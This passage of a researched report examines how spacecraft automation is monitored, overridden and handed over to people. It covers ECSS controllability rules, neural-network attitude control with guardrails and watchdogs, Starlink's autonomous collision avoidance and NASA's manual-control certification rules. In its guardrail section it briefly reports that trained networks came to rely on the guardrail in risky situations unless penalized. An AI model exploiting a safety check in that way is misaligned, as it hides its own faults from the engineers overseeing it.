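Once the link works, controllers need to know what the automation did and why. ECSS requires the spacecraft to report every significant action of its autonomous functions. An anomaly report must identify the anomaly, give its time, and include the input data of the software that detected it, as a snapshot or a longer record. Controllers can also call up any value that an autonomous function uses, including its thresholds. With this information they can check whether the software acted on a wrong sensor reading, whereas the crew of Gemini 8 had to guess.

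Some less obvious rules help operators understand the spacecraft's condition faster. Telemetry must make sense without a record of earlier commands or data, which helps an on-call engineer who has just logged in. The spacecraft must also measure equipment status directly, so that operators don't have to infer a valve's position from a change in temperature. For mission-critical functions, it needs at least two independent measurements.

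Detailed reports use up storage and radio time. Suppose a satellite records 2,000 readings of 2 bytes each every 8 seconds. Over a 95-minute orbit that makes 2.85 megabytes, and sending it at 64 kilobits per second takes 6 minutes, half the longest pass over a ground station. Recording every second would produce eight times as much data, too much to send in one pass, although ECSS calls for each pass to clear everything stored since the last one. Designers can save a detailed history for only the minutes around a fault, but the software has to recognise the fault.

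### Switching functions off and keeping them off

Operators who take control have to stop the software from undoing their work. Under the ECSS rules, they can individually switch each autonomous function on or off, whether routine or fault-handling, except for passive hardware such as fuses. Where fault detection relies on several inputs, they can disable a bad sensor's input without losing the whole protection. They can also command each thruster, reaction wheel or other actuator directly.

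A function that controllers switch off stays off across the spacecraft's normal modes until they switch it on again. Otherwise, a routine mode change could reactivate it during a repair. On Starliner in 2024, for example, controllers had to override the software that had shut down the thrusters, and they would not have wanted it to resume unannounced. Safe mode has separate settings, so controllers can turn off a troublesome monitor for everyday operations and still have it available in an emergency.

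An operator may forget to switch a protection back on. ECSS requires the regular telemetry to include the on/off status of every fault monitor, but this helps only if someone checks it. Testing is also difficult because thirty functions that can each be on or off have more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations. Engineers can test only the likely ones.

Switching off a function can also invalidate the handover calculation. If controllers disable the software that reacts to a low battery, they have to react themselves within the time the battery allows. A fault that the spacecraft used to handle in seconds may then need a controller within an hour, although the team has planned for a 72-hour ground response. Before switching off a protection, controllers should compare the available and required time again and set a time for turning it back on.

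### Old commands in new circumstances

A spacecraft often carries a schedule of commands that controllers loaded days earlier. Suppose the schedule contains an engine burn at 14:00, and at 13:40 a power fault makes the satellite turn its solar panels towards the Sun. If the burn goes ahead, it pushes the satellite in the wrong direction. ECSS requires the spacecraft to avoid or resolve such conflicts, as well as conflicts between two autonomous actions. The spacecraft can suspend the whole schedule during the recovery, but this also stops harmless commands, such as the day's observations.

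If the schedule resumes at 15:00, the spacecraft must not release commands whose time passed while the schedule was disabled. Otherwise, a burn planned for 14:00 would take place an hour late. Later commands may still be wrong because their writers assumed the burn would happen. A command to photograph a city at 16:00 could point the camera at the wrong place because the satellite is not in the expected orbit.

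Commands sent live can be out of date too. Signals typically take 25 minutes to travel both ways between Earth and Mars, so if a rover's controllers take an hour to decide, the rover has had 85 minutes to change by the time their command arrives. Eurasia Review points out that better networking doesn't remove this problem. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for links with long delays and interruptions, can store a command until a link opens and discard it after an expiry time. This prevents a command from arriving after it expires, but doesn't ensure that the command still suits the spacecraft.

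Several ECSS rules make outdated commands less harmful:

| Command | What can go wrong after a gap in contact | ECSS rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a switch to its other position | The spacecraft has already flipped it, so the command reverses the change. | A command must have the same effect throughout the mission. |
| Turn an antenna 10 degrees further | The antenna has moved in the meantime and ends up in the wrong place. | Commands must give absolute positions. |
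| Repeat a command that may not have arrived | The spacecraft carries it out twice. | Repetition must not cause permanent damage. |
| Change to another mode | The spacecraft no longer meets the conditions for that mode. | The spacecraft must block the change, unless controllers force it. |

These rules also have drawbacks. The last one, for example, can make the spacecraft reject a change that controllers have good reason to want. Controllers therefore need a way to force the change, but the standard's safety requirements no longer apply when they do.

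### Reconciling the two sides

Controllers also have to bring their picture of the spacecraft up to date. Eurasia Review treats the return of contact as a safety event in its own right, and the reconciliation it recommends could work like this:

1. The spacecraft sends its current mode, configuration and reserves, and holds back stored commands that could do serious damage.
2. It sends a log of the commands it carried out or rejected and the actions it took by itself. For each action, the log gives the rule that applied, the sensor data, the software version and the reserves at the time.
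3. Controllers run the log through a simulator. If the result differs from the reported state, the log is incomplete or something is wrong with the spacecraft.
4. They look for conflicts between old commands and the spacecraft's own recent actions, delete commands that no longer make sense, and renew permissions that have expired.
5. They send new commands that are valid only for the state they have just confirmed. If that state has changed by the time a command arrives, the spacecraft rejects it.

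Eurasia Review describes what the two sides should establish and record. The simulator check and the conditional commands are one possible way to do it. ECSS already requires most of the data needed, including confirmation that a command has arrived and taken effect.

Reconciliation uses contact time. If sending the log takes 4 minutes and checking it takes 5, a 12-minute pass leaves only 3 minutes for new commands. At Mars, a separate exchange to confirm the state would add 25 minutes on average, so controllers rely mainly on the condition attached to each command. If the condition is too strict, the spacecraft may reject a useful command because of a trivial difference, and controllers must try again. Orders to stop or to enter safe mode should skip reconciliation, because waiting for it could do more harm than acting on an outdated order.

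Eurasia Review recommends rehearsing these situations before launch. For a Mars mission, engineers could send an outdated command while some of the sensors are still recovering. For re-entry, they could make the blackout last longer than expected and have the instruments give conflicting readings. The tests should count missed opportunities as well as damage, since a spacecraft that refuses everything would otherwise score well.

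### When a neural network is flying

Operators learn less from a spacecraft's reports when a learned model controls it. When conventional software switches off a heater because the battery has fallen below 20 percent, the battery reading and the threshold explain the action. InnoCube's neural network takes in 39 numbers, such as rotation rates and wheel speeds, and produces three wheel commands. Even if the satellite reported all 42 numbers, an operator wouldn't know why the network produced those commands. If the commands were bad, the operator would also have no threshold to correct.

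The limits of a neural network are also harder to state. Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn, by up to 15 percent during training. Neural networks often work well within the range of conditions used in training and badly outside it, but nobody can list all the conditions that matter. In orbit, InnoCube's reaction wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after start-up, a delay the simulation had not included. The network still worked, but the team could only find that out by flying it.

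So far, mathematical proof helps only in simple cases. In their account of the US Air Force programme with the prototype interface for satellite operators, Hobbs and colleagues describe work with Stanford researchers on a neural network that docks one spacecraft with another. The researchers proved that the spacecraft would always reach its target without hitting it too fast, but only for motion in two dimensions and when it started within a limited area around the target. Designers therefore surround larger networks with simpler software whose behaviour they can check.

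### Guardrails that correct or replace the network

Safe mode is a crude guardrail. When the network issues a dangerous command, more refined guardrails either switch to a backup controller if the predicted flight path would break a limit, or adjust the command just enough to stay within the limit.

Suppose a spacecraft is 100 metres from a station and approaching at 0.9 metres per second. The speed limit in metres per second is the distance in metres divided by 100, so the margin is

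h = d / 100 − v = 100 / 100 − 0.9 = 0.1 metres per second

The network now commands an acceleration towards the station of 0.01 metres per second every second. This would break the limit in about 5 seconds, so a switching guardrail would soon give control to a backup that brakes. An adjusting guardrail can instead require that the margin shrink by no more than a tenth of its current value per second. The margin shrinks by v / 100 + a, where a is the acceleration, so the rule is

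0.9 / 100 + a ≤ 0.1 × 0.1

which gives a ≤ 0.001. The guardrail cuts the acceleration to a tenth of what the network commanded and leaves the network in control. If the margin gets much smaller, the same rule forces the spacecraft to brake.

Hobbs and colleagues combined 14 limits in this way, covering motion, temperature, power and distance from other objects. Adjustment doesn't work for every limit, so they handled the limit on total fuel use by switching to a backup. On processors suitable for space, the networks and most versions of the guardrail needed well under 2 milliseconds per decision, out of the 100 milliseconds available to a controller that acts ten times a second.

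A guardrail can also hide a bad network. In training experiments, networks came to depend on the guardrail in risky situations unless they were penalized each time it intervened. Controllers who switch off a guardrail during a takeover should therefore be wary of leaving the network in charge.

Guardrails can check human commands as well. In a laboratory test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller, and the guardrail kept the test platform from pointing a sensor into a forbidden zone. A guardrail that stayed on after a handover might have made Progress M-34 brake earlier, if the ship had been able to measure its distance from Mir. A guardrail could also block an operator acting on information that the software doesn't have, so the operator needs a way to turn it off.

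InnoCube's Safety Cage is simpler because it can only switch the network off. Operators can change its limits from the ground. The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the limits were 1,500 on two axes and 700 on the third. Experiments could last at most 15 minutes. In one such experiment on 17 December 2025, the network completed seven turns, taking 44 to 96 seconds each time to settle within one degree of the target.

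*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that the Safety Cage never had to intervene in the experiments, so the flights tested the network far more than its fallback. The fallback is to send no commands, which would be wrong for a robot holding on to another spacecraft, because the robot may need to keep still or retreat in a controlled way.

InnoCube's telemetry also shows how a monitor could intervene needlessly. On the third axis, the measured wheel speed once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) although the wheel's real speed had not changed. With a limit of 700 rpm, a similar jump could cause a monitor that reacts to single readings to stop a healthy network at a true speed of just over 515 rpm. The ECSS rule against acting on a single reading would prevent this.

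Another approach is to check each command in a simulation before the spacecraft carries it out. Shield AI (2026) announced in August that its AI pilot, Hivemind, had run aboard a satellite for the first time. Over 24 hours, Hivemind generated and executed 189 commands, all approved by Sedaro's checking framework, according to Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite*. This is good evidence that a satellite can keep working with such a check in place, but because all 189 commands were approved, it doesn't show whether the framework can catch bad ones.

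### Watchdogs that predict trouble

A watchdog can warn an operator or trigger a backup before the spacecraft reaches a limit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one on data from a small satellite in low orbit. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The watchdog estimated the probability of meeting both requirements from activity inside the network and statistics from earlier simulations.

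The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement about 1,250 seconds into the test. The watchdog's estimate had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. That would be enough time for an operator with a live link to look into the problem, and more than enough for on-board software to switch controllers.

However, a backup controller probably couldn't have done better. If the Sun is θ degrees from the target, a sensor that stays 45 degrees from the Sun misses the target by at least 45 − θ degrees. Once θ falls below 15 degrees, no controller can meet both requirements. The network missed the target because it was correctly avoiding the Sun, so the watchdog predicted a difficult situation rather than a network error. One flight also can't show how often a watchdog raises false alarms.

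### Flying without authority

Before giving a network control of a spacecraft, engineers can run the network on board without authority to act. The existing controller flies the spacecraft while the engineers record what the network would have done. This is a safe way to find software crashes, timing problems and strange reactions to real sensor data.

Running the network while the existing controller flies the satellite is a weaker test of flying skill, because the network never has to deal with the results of its own commands. If the network would have turned the satellite slightly too far, the existing controller still makes the correct turn, and a second later the network starts again from a good position. Its small errors never add up as they would if it were in control. Hobbs and colleagues criticise tests with recorded data for the same reason, and argue that every stage of testing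 should let the network's decisions affect what happens next.

Before their flight, they ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the satellite's processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added a copy of its attitude-control board. The processor tests uncovered an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. They also showed that the network had to issue commands less often to give the satellite time to settle between turns. The flight closely matched the ground tests.

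Eighteen hardware tests are enough to find such errors but not to demonstrate reliability. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, a failure rate of 15 percent would be hard to rule out, because

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05

which means that a network with that failure rate would still pass all 18 about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 perfect tests. The hardware tests also didn't include faulty sensors or actuators, which are among the conditions most likely to lead to a handover.

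Safeguards can also fly without authority to act, as the watchdog and guardrails did on AFRL's satellite. This can measure how often they would have intervened unnecessarily, but it can't test the switch to the backup, which has to start from whatever state the network leaves behind. On InnoCube, for example, turning off wheels that are still spinning fast could set the satellite rotating. Engineers should therefore also trigger the switch deliberately, when the spacecraft has plenty of time to recover.

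A network that loses its authority also needs a way to regain it. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) proposes one for satellites that use AI to filter their observations. When monitoring casts doubt on the filter, an AI agent on board investigates while reversible safeguards preserve the data. The agent can only make proposals, and fixed rules determine whether the satellite may commit resources, permanently discard data or activate a new model. People on the ground label the data, adapt the model and sign the new version. The satellite regains the authority to discard data only after that version passes its checks, so it needs spare storage to hold the data until then. A flight controller could return to service in a similar way. After a fallback, it would run without authority until operators had compared its commands with those of the backup.

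## Collision avoidance by satellites that steer themselves

A satellite that turns the wrong way mostly harms its own operator, but one that changes its orbit can also endanger other operators' satellites. Collision avoidance is the autonomous function that most often changes a satellite's orbit. A handover during collision avoidance can involve two operators, neither of whom can command the other's satellite.

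### From a warning to a manoeuvre

A conjunction here is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, not a solar conjunction, which interrupts radio links. According to NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026), operators send the US Space Force their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres. The Space Force compares these with a catalogue of tracked satellites and debris, and sends back a conjunction data message for each close approach. The message gives the time of closest approach, the expected position and velocity of both objects, and the uncertainty in those figures.

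The operator calculates the probability of a collision, and most of the industry acts when it exceeds 1 in 10,000. NASA recommends a manoeuvre that lowers it by a factor of at least about 30, to about 1 in 300,000. Before commanding a manoeuvre, the operator has to check that the tracking data are recent enough to trust, since a manoeuvre planned from bad data can make a collision more likely. The operator also has to screen the new path, because it may lead towards another object.

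The operator must then decide how long to wait. Most alarming conjunctions become harmless as new tracking data reduce the uncertainty, so patience saves fuel and interruptions. But a late manoeuvre has to be larger. In a nearly circular orbit, a small push along the direction of flight shifts a satellite along its track by roughly

shift = 3 × change in speed × time

so moving it by 1 kilometre takes a change of about 0.7 centimetres per second 13 hours ahead, and about 3 centimetres per second 3 hours ahead.

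Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, leaves collision-avoidance decisions to software. SpaceX uploads the screening results, and each satellite assesses the risk and carries out its own manoeuvre. According to SpaceX (2026), in a half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, which is over 300 times stricter than the usual threshold. They also apply a minimum distance. They don't wait to coordinate with the other operator, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026).

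### One manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, the sum of the two figures in SpaceX's report. That is 39 percent more than in the previous six months, and an average of 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds.

If a controller had to approve each avoidance maneuver and took ten minutes, the work would total 190 hours a day, enough to fill eight seats around the clock. With five or six people per seat, SpaceX would need 40 to 48 controllers, plus some extra for busy periods, which a company of its size could afford. If each maneuver took two hours of analysis, it would need 95 seats and around 500 people.

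The ten-minute version is affordable but probably not worth much. A controller could do little in that time except read the software's own numbers, and the right answer would nearly always be yes or "it doesn't matter". If every one of the 207,152 conjunctions had been exactly at the threshold, and no satellite had moved, the expected number of collisions would have been

207,152 × 3 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.06

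The real figure would be higher because some conjunctions were well above the threshold. Even so, a controller could work for years without seeing a case in which approval made the difference, and people are bad at this sort of monitoring.

Infobae reports that SpaceX expects its satellites' manoeuvres to increase to more than a million a year from 2030. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, warns in the same article that each manoeuvre still leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which adds up to a serious risk over a million manoeuvres. His figure looks too high for Starlink, whose satellites start manoeuvring at a lower collision probability than that. If each manoeuvre left a risk of 1 in 100 million, a million of them would leave a 1 percent chance of a collision.

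Collision probabilities assume that the other satellite stays on its predicted path. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. SpaceX has an interest in blaming other operators, but a calculated probability is still unreliable if the other satellite has just moved.

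### Thirteen hours before closest approach

Most other operators still leave these decisions to people, so the calculation of available and required time applies to them. Take an illustrative satellite whose last usable contact is 3 hours before closest approach. Analysis and command preparation take 2 hours, and coordination with the other operator takes 8. The handover must then begin at least

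3 + 2 + 8 = 13 hours

before closest approach. If the operators start with 13 hours to go, they agree on who moves with 5 hours left and send the command at the last contact. Any delay means missing it.

The answer changes a lot with the way the operators work:

| Way of working | Latest start (hours before closest approach) |
| --- | --- |
| One step after another | 13 |
| The same, with a margin of half the 10 hours of work | 18 |
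| Analysis during the coordination | 11 |
| Screening of the new path, which can take 16 hours, during the coordination | 21 |
| No coordination, because the operators have already agreed who moves | 5 |

The 16-hour figure comes from NASA's handbook. The Space Force screens paths once every 8 hours, so an operator whose file just misses one round may have to wait for the next round and then for its results.

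An operator who must begin 21 hours ahead will prepare many manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary, and will take up the other operator's time with them.

### Two operators and one conjunction

The first well-known case involving Starlink occurred on 2 September 2019, when ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, to avoid a Starlink satellite. The two operators had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and ESA understood that SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite. Later updates raised the probability to more than 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said afterwards that a bug in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the new messages. ESA went ahead alone, and Aeolus fired its thrusters about half an orbit before closest approach.

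The operators had five days, far more than any of the starting times above, but lost that time because of one broken pager. The outcome was safe because ESA could still act without an answer. If the SpaceX operator had responded late and moved the Starlink as well, the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out.

In spring 2021 a newly launched OneWeb satellite was climbing through Starlink's altitude when the two companies received a conjunction warning. OneWeb told reporters that the satellites had come within about 60 metres of each other, and that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer clear. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss, that the probability of a collision had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, and that the satellites would have missed each other anyway. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee,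 2025) still describes the satellites as having come dangerously close.

The two companies were competitors, and each had a reason to favour its own version of events. Both accounts can be partly true, since satellites can pass close together with a low probability of collision if both paths are known accurately. Either way, OneWeb's account points to a real difficulty, because an operator who wants to move a satellite needs to know that the other satellite's software won't respond with its own manoeuvre.

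Similar disputes have continued. SpaceX reported that a spacecraft of the Japanese company Astroscale had made an unannounced manoeuvre. Astroscale replied that it had given advance notice and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*.

On 10 December 2025 a recently launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025* attributes the distance to Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president. Three weeks later Nicolls said the company would lower more than 4,000 satellites from about 550 to 480 kilometres to make space safer. Researchers in China claim the close pass was the reason.

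Planning a handover is hardest just after a launch. SpaceX's report describes a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of launch screening and when the Space Force has catalogued the new satellites. During that gap there may be no warning to act on. Operators can shorten it by uploading their own predictions of the satellites' paths soon after deployment, but many don't.

### Agreeing beforehand who moves

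To avoid two satellites dodging at once, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA's would keep to their planned paths unless SpaceX says otherwise (NASA, *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, 2021). The agreement was published in March 2021, when Starlink had just over 1,000 satellites (Via Satellite, 2021).

The agreement also covers cases where a launch problem or a fault in guidance or propulsion leaves a Starlink unable to move, and NASA may have to move its spacecraft instead. If NASA needs to make an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours, it contacts SpaceX and tries to give at least 8 hours' notice, and SpaceX can upload fresh warning data to its satellites. These are promises of "reasonable efforts", and they create no legal claims beyond existing law.

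Without such an agreement, a crewed spacecraft may have to be the one to move. Ormsbee notes that China's Tiangong station manoeuvred twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites.

For satellites passing through Starlink's altitudes on the way to another orbit, SpaceX usually agrees to divide responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while closest approach is still far off, and Starlink takes over nearer the time. If the other operator does too little or nothing, the Starlink satellite can still move. The operators don't need to contact each other at every conjunction. This handover has a fixed deadline, and it works only if the other satellite doesn't maneuver after its turn ends.

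SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months, or for less than half a percent of its manoeuvres. Outside these agreements, other satellites moved for Starlinks fewer than 20 times. In practice Starlink mostly gives way, which benefits other operators as long as its software works.

Coordinating avoidance is harder when both satellites steer themselves. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues write in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that highly automated constellations can operate safely with current methods except when they are near each other, because no procedure exists for exchanging plans quickly enough. NASA and SpaceX have since tested one. An operator submits a satellite's path to SpaceX's screening service, receives a list of predicted close approaches and can accept responsibility for moving. NASA reports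 that its Starling satellites accepted that responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

Screening looks about a week ahead, and the 2019 case shows that people can have days to consult each other, but they lack the capacity to discuss more than a thousand cases a day. Ormsbee wants the law to recognise consultations between machines because automatic systems make split-second decisions and leave no time for the consultations the Outer Space Treaty calls for. This argument overstates the time pressure.

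### Four arrangements

Operators can combine people and automation in four main ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | The satellite stays on course, and the risk remains | Time to analyse each case and a contact window for the command |
| Human veto | The satellite moves as planned | Contact to receive the plan, and again to stop it |
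| Pausing the automation | The satellite stays on course until the pause ends | A request that arrives before the manoeuvre, and an agreed end |
| Agreed right of way | The operator with the duty moves | Up-to-date information on who is able to move |

Human approval makes sense for a single satellite with a few manoeuvres a year, because a controller can examine each case properly. It is also the safer default when a bad manoeuvre could do more harm than the conjunction, for example near a crewed station. For Starlink, controllers would end up rubber-stamping manoeuvres, as described above.

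A veto suits routine manoeuvres better, because people need to look only at the exceptions. Software could pick out cases where the other spacecraft can also manoeuvre or has a crew. Someone still has to receive the plan in time to veto it, and a late veto can cause trouble because other operators may already have planned around the announced manoeuvre. NASA's handbook therefore recommends carrying out an announced manoeuvre as planned unless safety requires a change.

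Pausing automatic avoidance helps when the other operator wants to move, as OneWeb did. The paused satellite is unprotected against other collisions, but the risk is small if the pause is short. A Starlink satellite manoeuvres about 40 times a year, so a 13-hour pause would block another manoeuvre about 6 percent of the time. The greater danger is that somebody forgets to end the pause, so it should expire automatically.

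Agreed right of way is the only one of the four options that needs no exchange of messages during the conjunction, and it cut the handover in the example from 13 hours to 5. It is probably the best choice for operators whose satellites often pass close to each other. It fails when the satellite that is supposed to move has a broken thruster and nobody has been told, so it needs one of the other three as a backup.

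Operators can also use the size of a manoeuvre to decide whether a satellite may make it on its own. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), a summary of an article in The Space Review, credits ESA with a proposal to separate assessing the situation, deciding and having the authority to act. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, within limits, while large orbit changes would need stricter conditions and coordination. A high collision probability alone would then not permit a satellite to move.

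### What ESA and NASA ask for

ESA (2023) requires operators of its missions to assess a warning above the threshold in less than 4 hours. If the warning arrives at least 12 hours before closest approach, a working satellite that can manoeuvre must do so. The operator first tries to agree a plan with the other satellite's operator, and satellites in transit give way to those holding a fixed altitude. If coordination is impossible, the operator makes its own plan.

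Under ESA's *Space Debris Mitigation Compliance Verification Guidelines* (2025), collision avoidance procedures must name a point at which the operator acts if the other satellite's operator hasn't answered, a situation ESA faced with Aeolus. Missions should have at least 12 hours of staff coverage, including on-call time.

If that means 12 hours a day, coverage alone can't meet the deadlines. If a warning came in just after the shift ended at 20:00, for an approach 12 hours later, no one would act on it until the satellites were passing each other. The operator in the example above, who needs 13 hours, would also be too late unless they did the analysis during the coordination or agreed beforehand which satellite would move.

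ESA accepts an automated assessment for meeting the 4-hour limit. Its guidelines suggest automating ground systems or letting the satellite manoeuvre by itself, provided that the operator has validated the ground automation. ESA's 15 requirements for managing collision risk during operations do not include the ability for controllers to stop an automatic manoeuvre. Controllers of a satellite built to the ECSS operability standard could do so anyway, because they can switch off each autonomous function.

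NASA's binding procedure for its own missions, *NASA Spacecraft Conjunction Analysis and Collision Avoidance for Space Environment Protection* (2023), explicitly calls for a capability to halt automatic manoeuvres for safety reasons, and for its use when required. Projects submit manoeuvre plans at least 24 hours ahead, which fits the 21 hours in the table, and agree on a separate procedure for emergencies. NASA's specialists recommend whether to avoid a conjunction, but the project manager decides. Each project can agree on documented deviations from these rules.

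For everyone else, the handbook recommends that operators of automated constellations be able to pause or abort any planned manoeuvre, and to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator's spacecraft manoeuvres. It also recommends that they send their plans to the ground early enough for screening, which can mean 16 hours ahead. A satellite that plans a manoeuvre 6 hours before closest approach can't meet that, and controllers who learn of the plan so late have little basis for stopping it. NASA and industry are working on a system that would screen new paths almost immediately and let two spacecraft coordinate which of them moves. NASA hopes that the US government's future traffic coordination service will include it.

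## Certifying crewed spacecraft: NASA's manual-control rules and the Starship dispute

NASA requires that people be able to take control of any spacecraft that carries its astronauts, whereas it only recommends that people be able to stop an automatic manoeuvre on satellites run by other operators. The requirement is a condition of human-rating certification, NASA's documented authorization to fly people on a space system within set limits. The NASA Administrator grants this certification before the first crewed flight, and it covers only the types of mission that NASA has defined for the spacecraft. Private flights in which NASA isn't responsible for the crew fall under government licensing instead.

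The technical conditions are in NASA-STD-8719.29, the human-rating standard of December 2023. NASA copied them unchanged from an older document and said it would revise them later to suit its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships. NASA still lists the 2023 version among its human-rating documents.

Lunar landers have their own rulebook, HEOMD-003. Its third version, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), repeats most of the standard's control rules almost word for word and adds some for the Moon. NASA's Associate Administrator, who ranks below the Administrator, certifies these systems.

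### What the crew must be able to do

Under the standard, the crew must be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose that switching a lunar lander to manual interrupts its engine for two seconds. Lunar gravity is 1.62 metres per second squared, so the lander's descent speeds up by

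2 × 1.62 ≈ 3.2 metres per second

High above the surface, the pilot has time to cancel an engine shutdown. If the shutdown happens 5 metres up, with the lander descending at 2 metres per second, the lander hits the ground after about 1.5 seconds, before the engine restarts. The override rule would let designers block the switch near the ground.

The rule on manual control has no such exception. The crew must be able to fly any path the spacecraft is physically capable of flying, so their commands must at least bypass the guidance software and go straight to the flight control system, which turns the commands into engine and thruster firings. NASA considers an independent flight control system more robust because it keeps working when the normal one fails.

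A menu of options from the guidance software doesn't count as manual control, partly because a pilot who can only choose from it can't correct a navigation error. If the navigation software calculates that a lander is 30 metres higher than it really is, every landing path on the menu contains the same error.

The spacecraft must also be easy to fly by hand. Pilots rate this on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable, and NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3 when no failure has degraded the controls. After a failure, or in an inherently difficult phase, NASA may accept ratings of 4 to 6. Handovers often follow failures, so planners should measure takeover times with degraded controls too.

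A crew must be able to order an approaching uncrewed craft to hold, continue or break away. Similarly, astronauts on the Moon must be able to send commands to an uncrewed lander descending near them if that would prevent a catastrophe. HEOMD-003 extends the crew's control over a visiting craft beyond docking, until the visitor's guidance system is safe and the joined craft can control their attitude. This would cover a case like Nauka, whose thrusters started firing a few hours after it docked.

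The system must also tolerate at least one accidental input from an operator without a catastrophe, even if something else has already failed. Designers might meet this rule by asking the pilot to confirm a switch to manual control, but this would slow the takeover.

### Where the machine keeps control

NASA exempts roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres) of a launch from the manual control rule if engineers find that structural and thermal limits cancel out the benefits of manual control. A rocket has to follow a narrow path through the atmosphere to stay within those limits, and the crew usually knows that path only from the guidance system, so a pilot would just be copying the computer. The rule also doesn't apply when there is nothing to steer, as when a capsule hangs under its parachutes.

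The standard also requires the spacecraft to abort a launch automatically when it detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically. Both the crew and ground controllers must be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the software. NASA counts three crewed launch vehicles that failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, one Space Shuttle and two Soyuz. Both Soyuz crews survived, which NASA attributes to their abort system.

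HEOMD-003 also requires a lander leaving the Moon to be able to complete its ascent without help from the crew or Earth. Bayt explains that the crew may not be able to give commands in time, and that the forces of the ascent could even incapacitate them temporarily. The crew can still override the manoeuvre.

Software failures are harder to plan for, because spare computers running the same program can all fail on the same unexpected input. Restarting them may take longer than the crew has. Under HEOMD-003, the preferred safeguard is a backup that works differently from the main system, but a repair is acceptable if it is quick enough. If neither is practical, the programme can ask to accept the risk, including in "blackout zones", phases of flight in which the available safeguards don't leave enough time to prevent a catastrophe. The programme has to give its reasons in writing and acknowledge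 before the flight that no handover is possible.

### No fixed takeover time

Neither NASA-STD-8719.29 nor the technical requirements in HEOMD-003 sets a maximum time for a takeover. They refer instead to the "time to effect", the time between a hazard occurring and its effects appearing. For example, crews must receive warnings early enough given the fault's time to effect.

The time to effect is longer than the available time. In the docking example, the cargo ship would hit the station after 100 seconds, but the crew must act within 75 seconds because braking takes the other 25. A programme that compares its takeover time with the time to effect could therefore approve a handover that comes too late.

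HEOMD-003 also requires programmes to meet all of NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for crew health and human factors, or propose an equivalent that NASA accepts. Programmes therefore have to check that standard for timing limits on particular displays or tasks. For certification, they must submit a human error analysis, a workload assessment, and results from tests with people at the controls. They could easily measure takeover times in these tests, but HEOMD-003 doesn't explicitly list those times as required evidence.

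One figure for all cases wouldn't work, as the docking example showed, but without any figure two programmes can comply with very different ideas of how quickly a crew has to respond. A programme could instead calculate a figure for each situation. Suppose a lander is descending at 2 metres per second towards a rock and has to land 50 metres to one side. If it tilts by 10 degrees while its engine keeps supporting its weight, it accelerates sideways at

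1.62 × tan 10° ≈ 0.29 metres per second squared

It speeds up for the first half of the distance and slows down for the second, which takes

2 × √(50 / 0.29) ≈ 26 seconds

If, as in the docking example, the crew needs 64.5 seconds to take over, including the margin, the handover must begin about 91 seconds before touchdown, at a height of about 180 metres. A crew already watching the site could begin lower. In either case, the certification could state the height below which the crew can no longer avoid a rock.

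### The disagreement over Starship

NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of its Starship rocket, and added Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander in 2023. The companies own the landers and NASA pays fixed prices for the service, so NASA has less control over the design than it had in the Apollo programme. It still decides whether to certify the landers.

On 10 March 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of these contracts. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* quotes it as saying that NASA's certification requires manual control during all phases of flight. The audit also notes that crews used manual backup control in all six Apollo landings. None of the exceptions above applies to a lunar descent, because the engines are running and there is no atmosphere.

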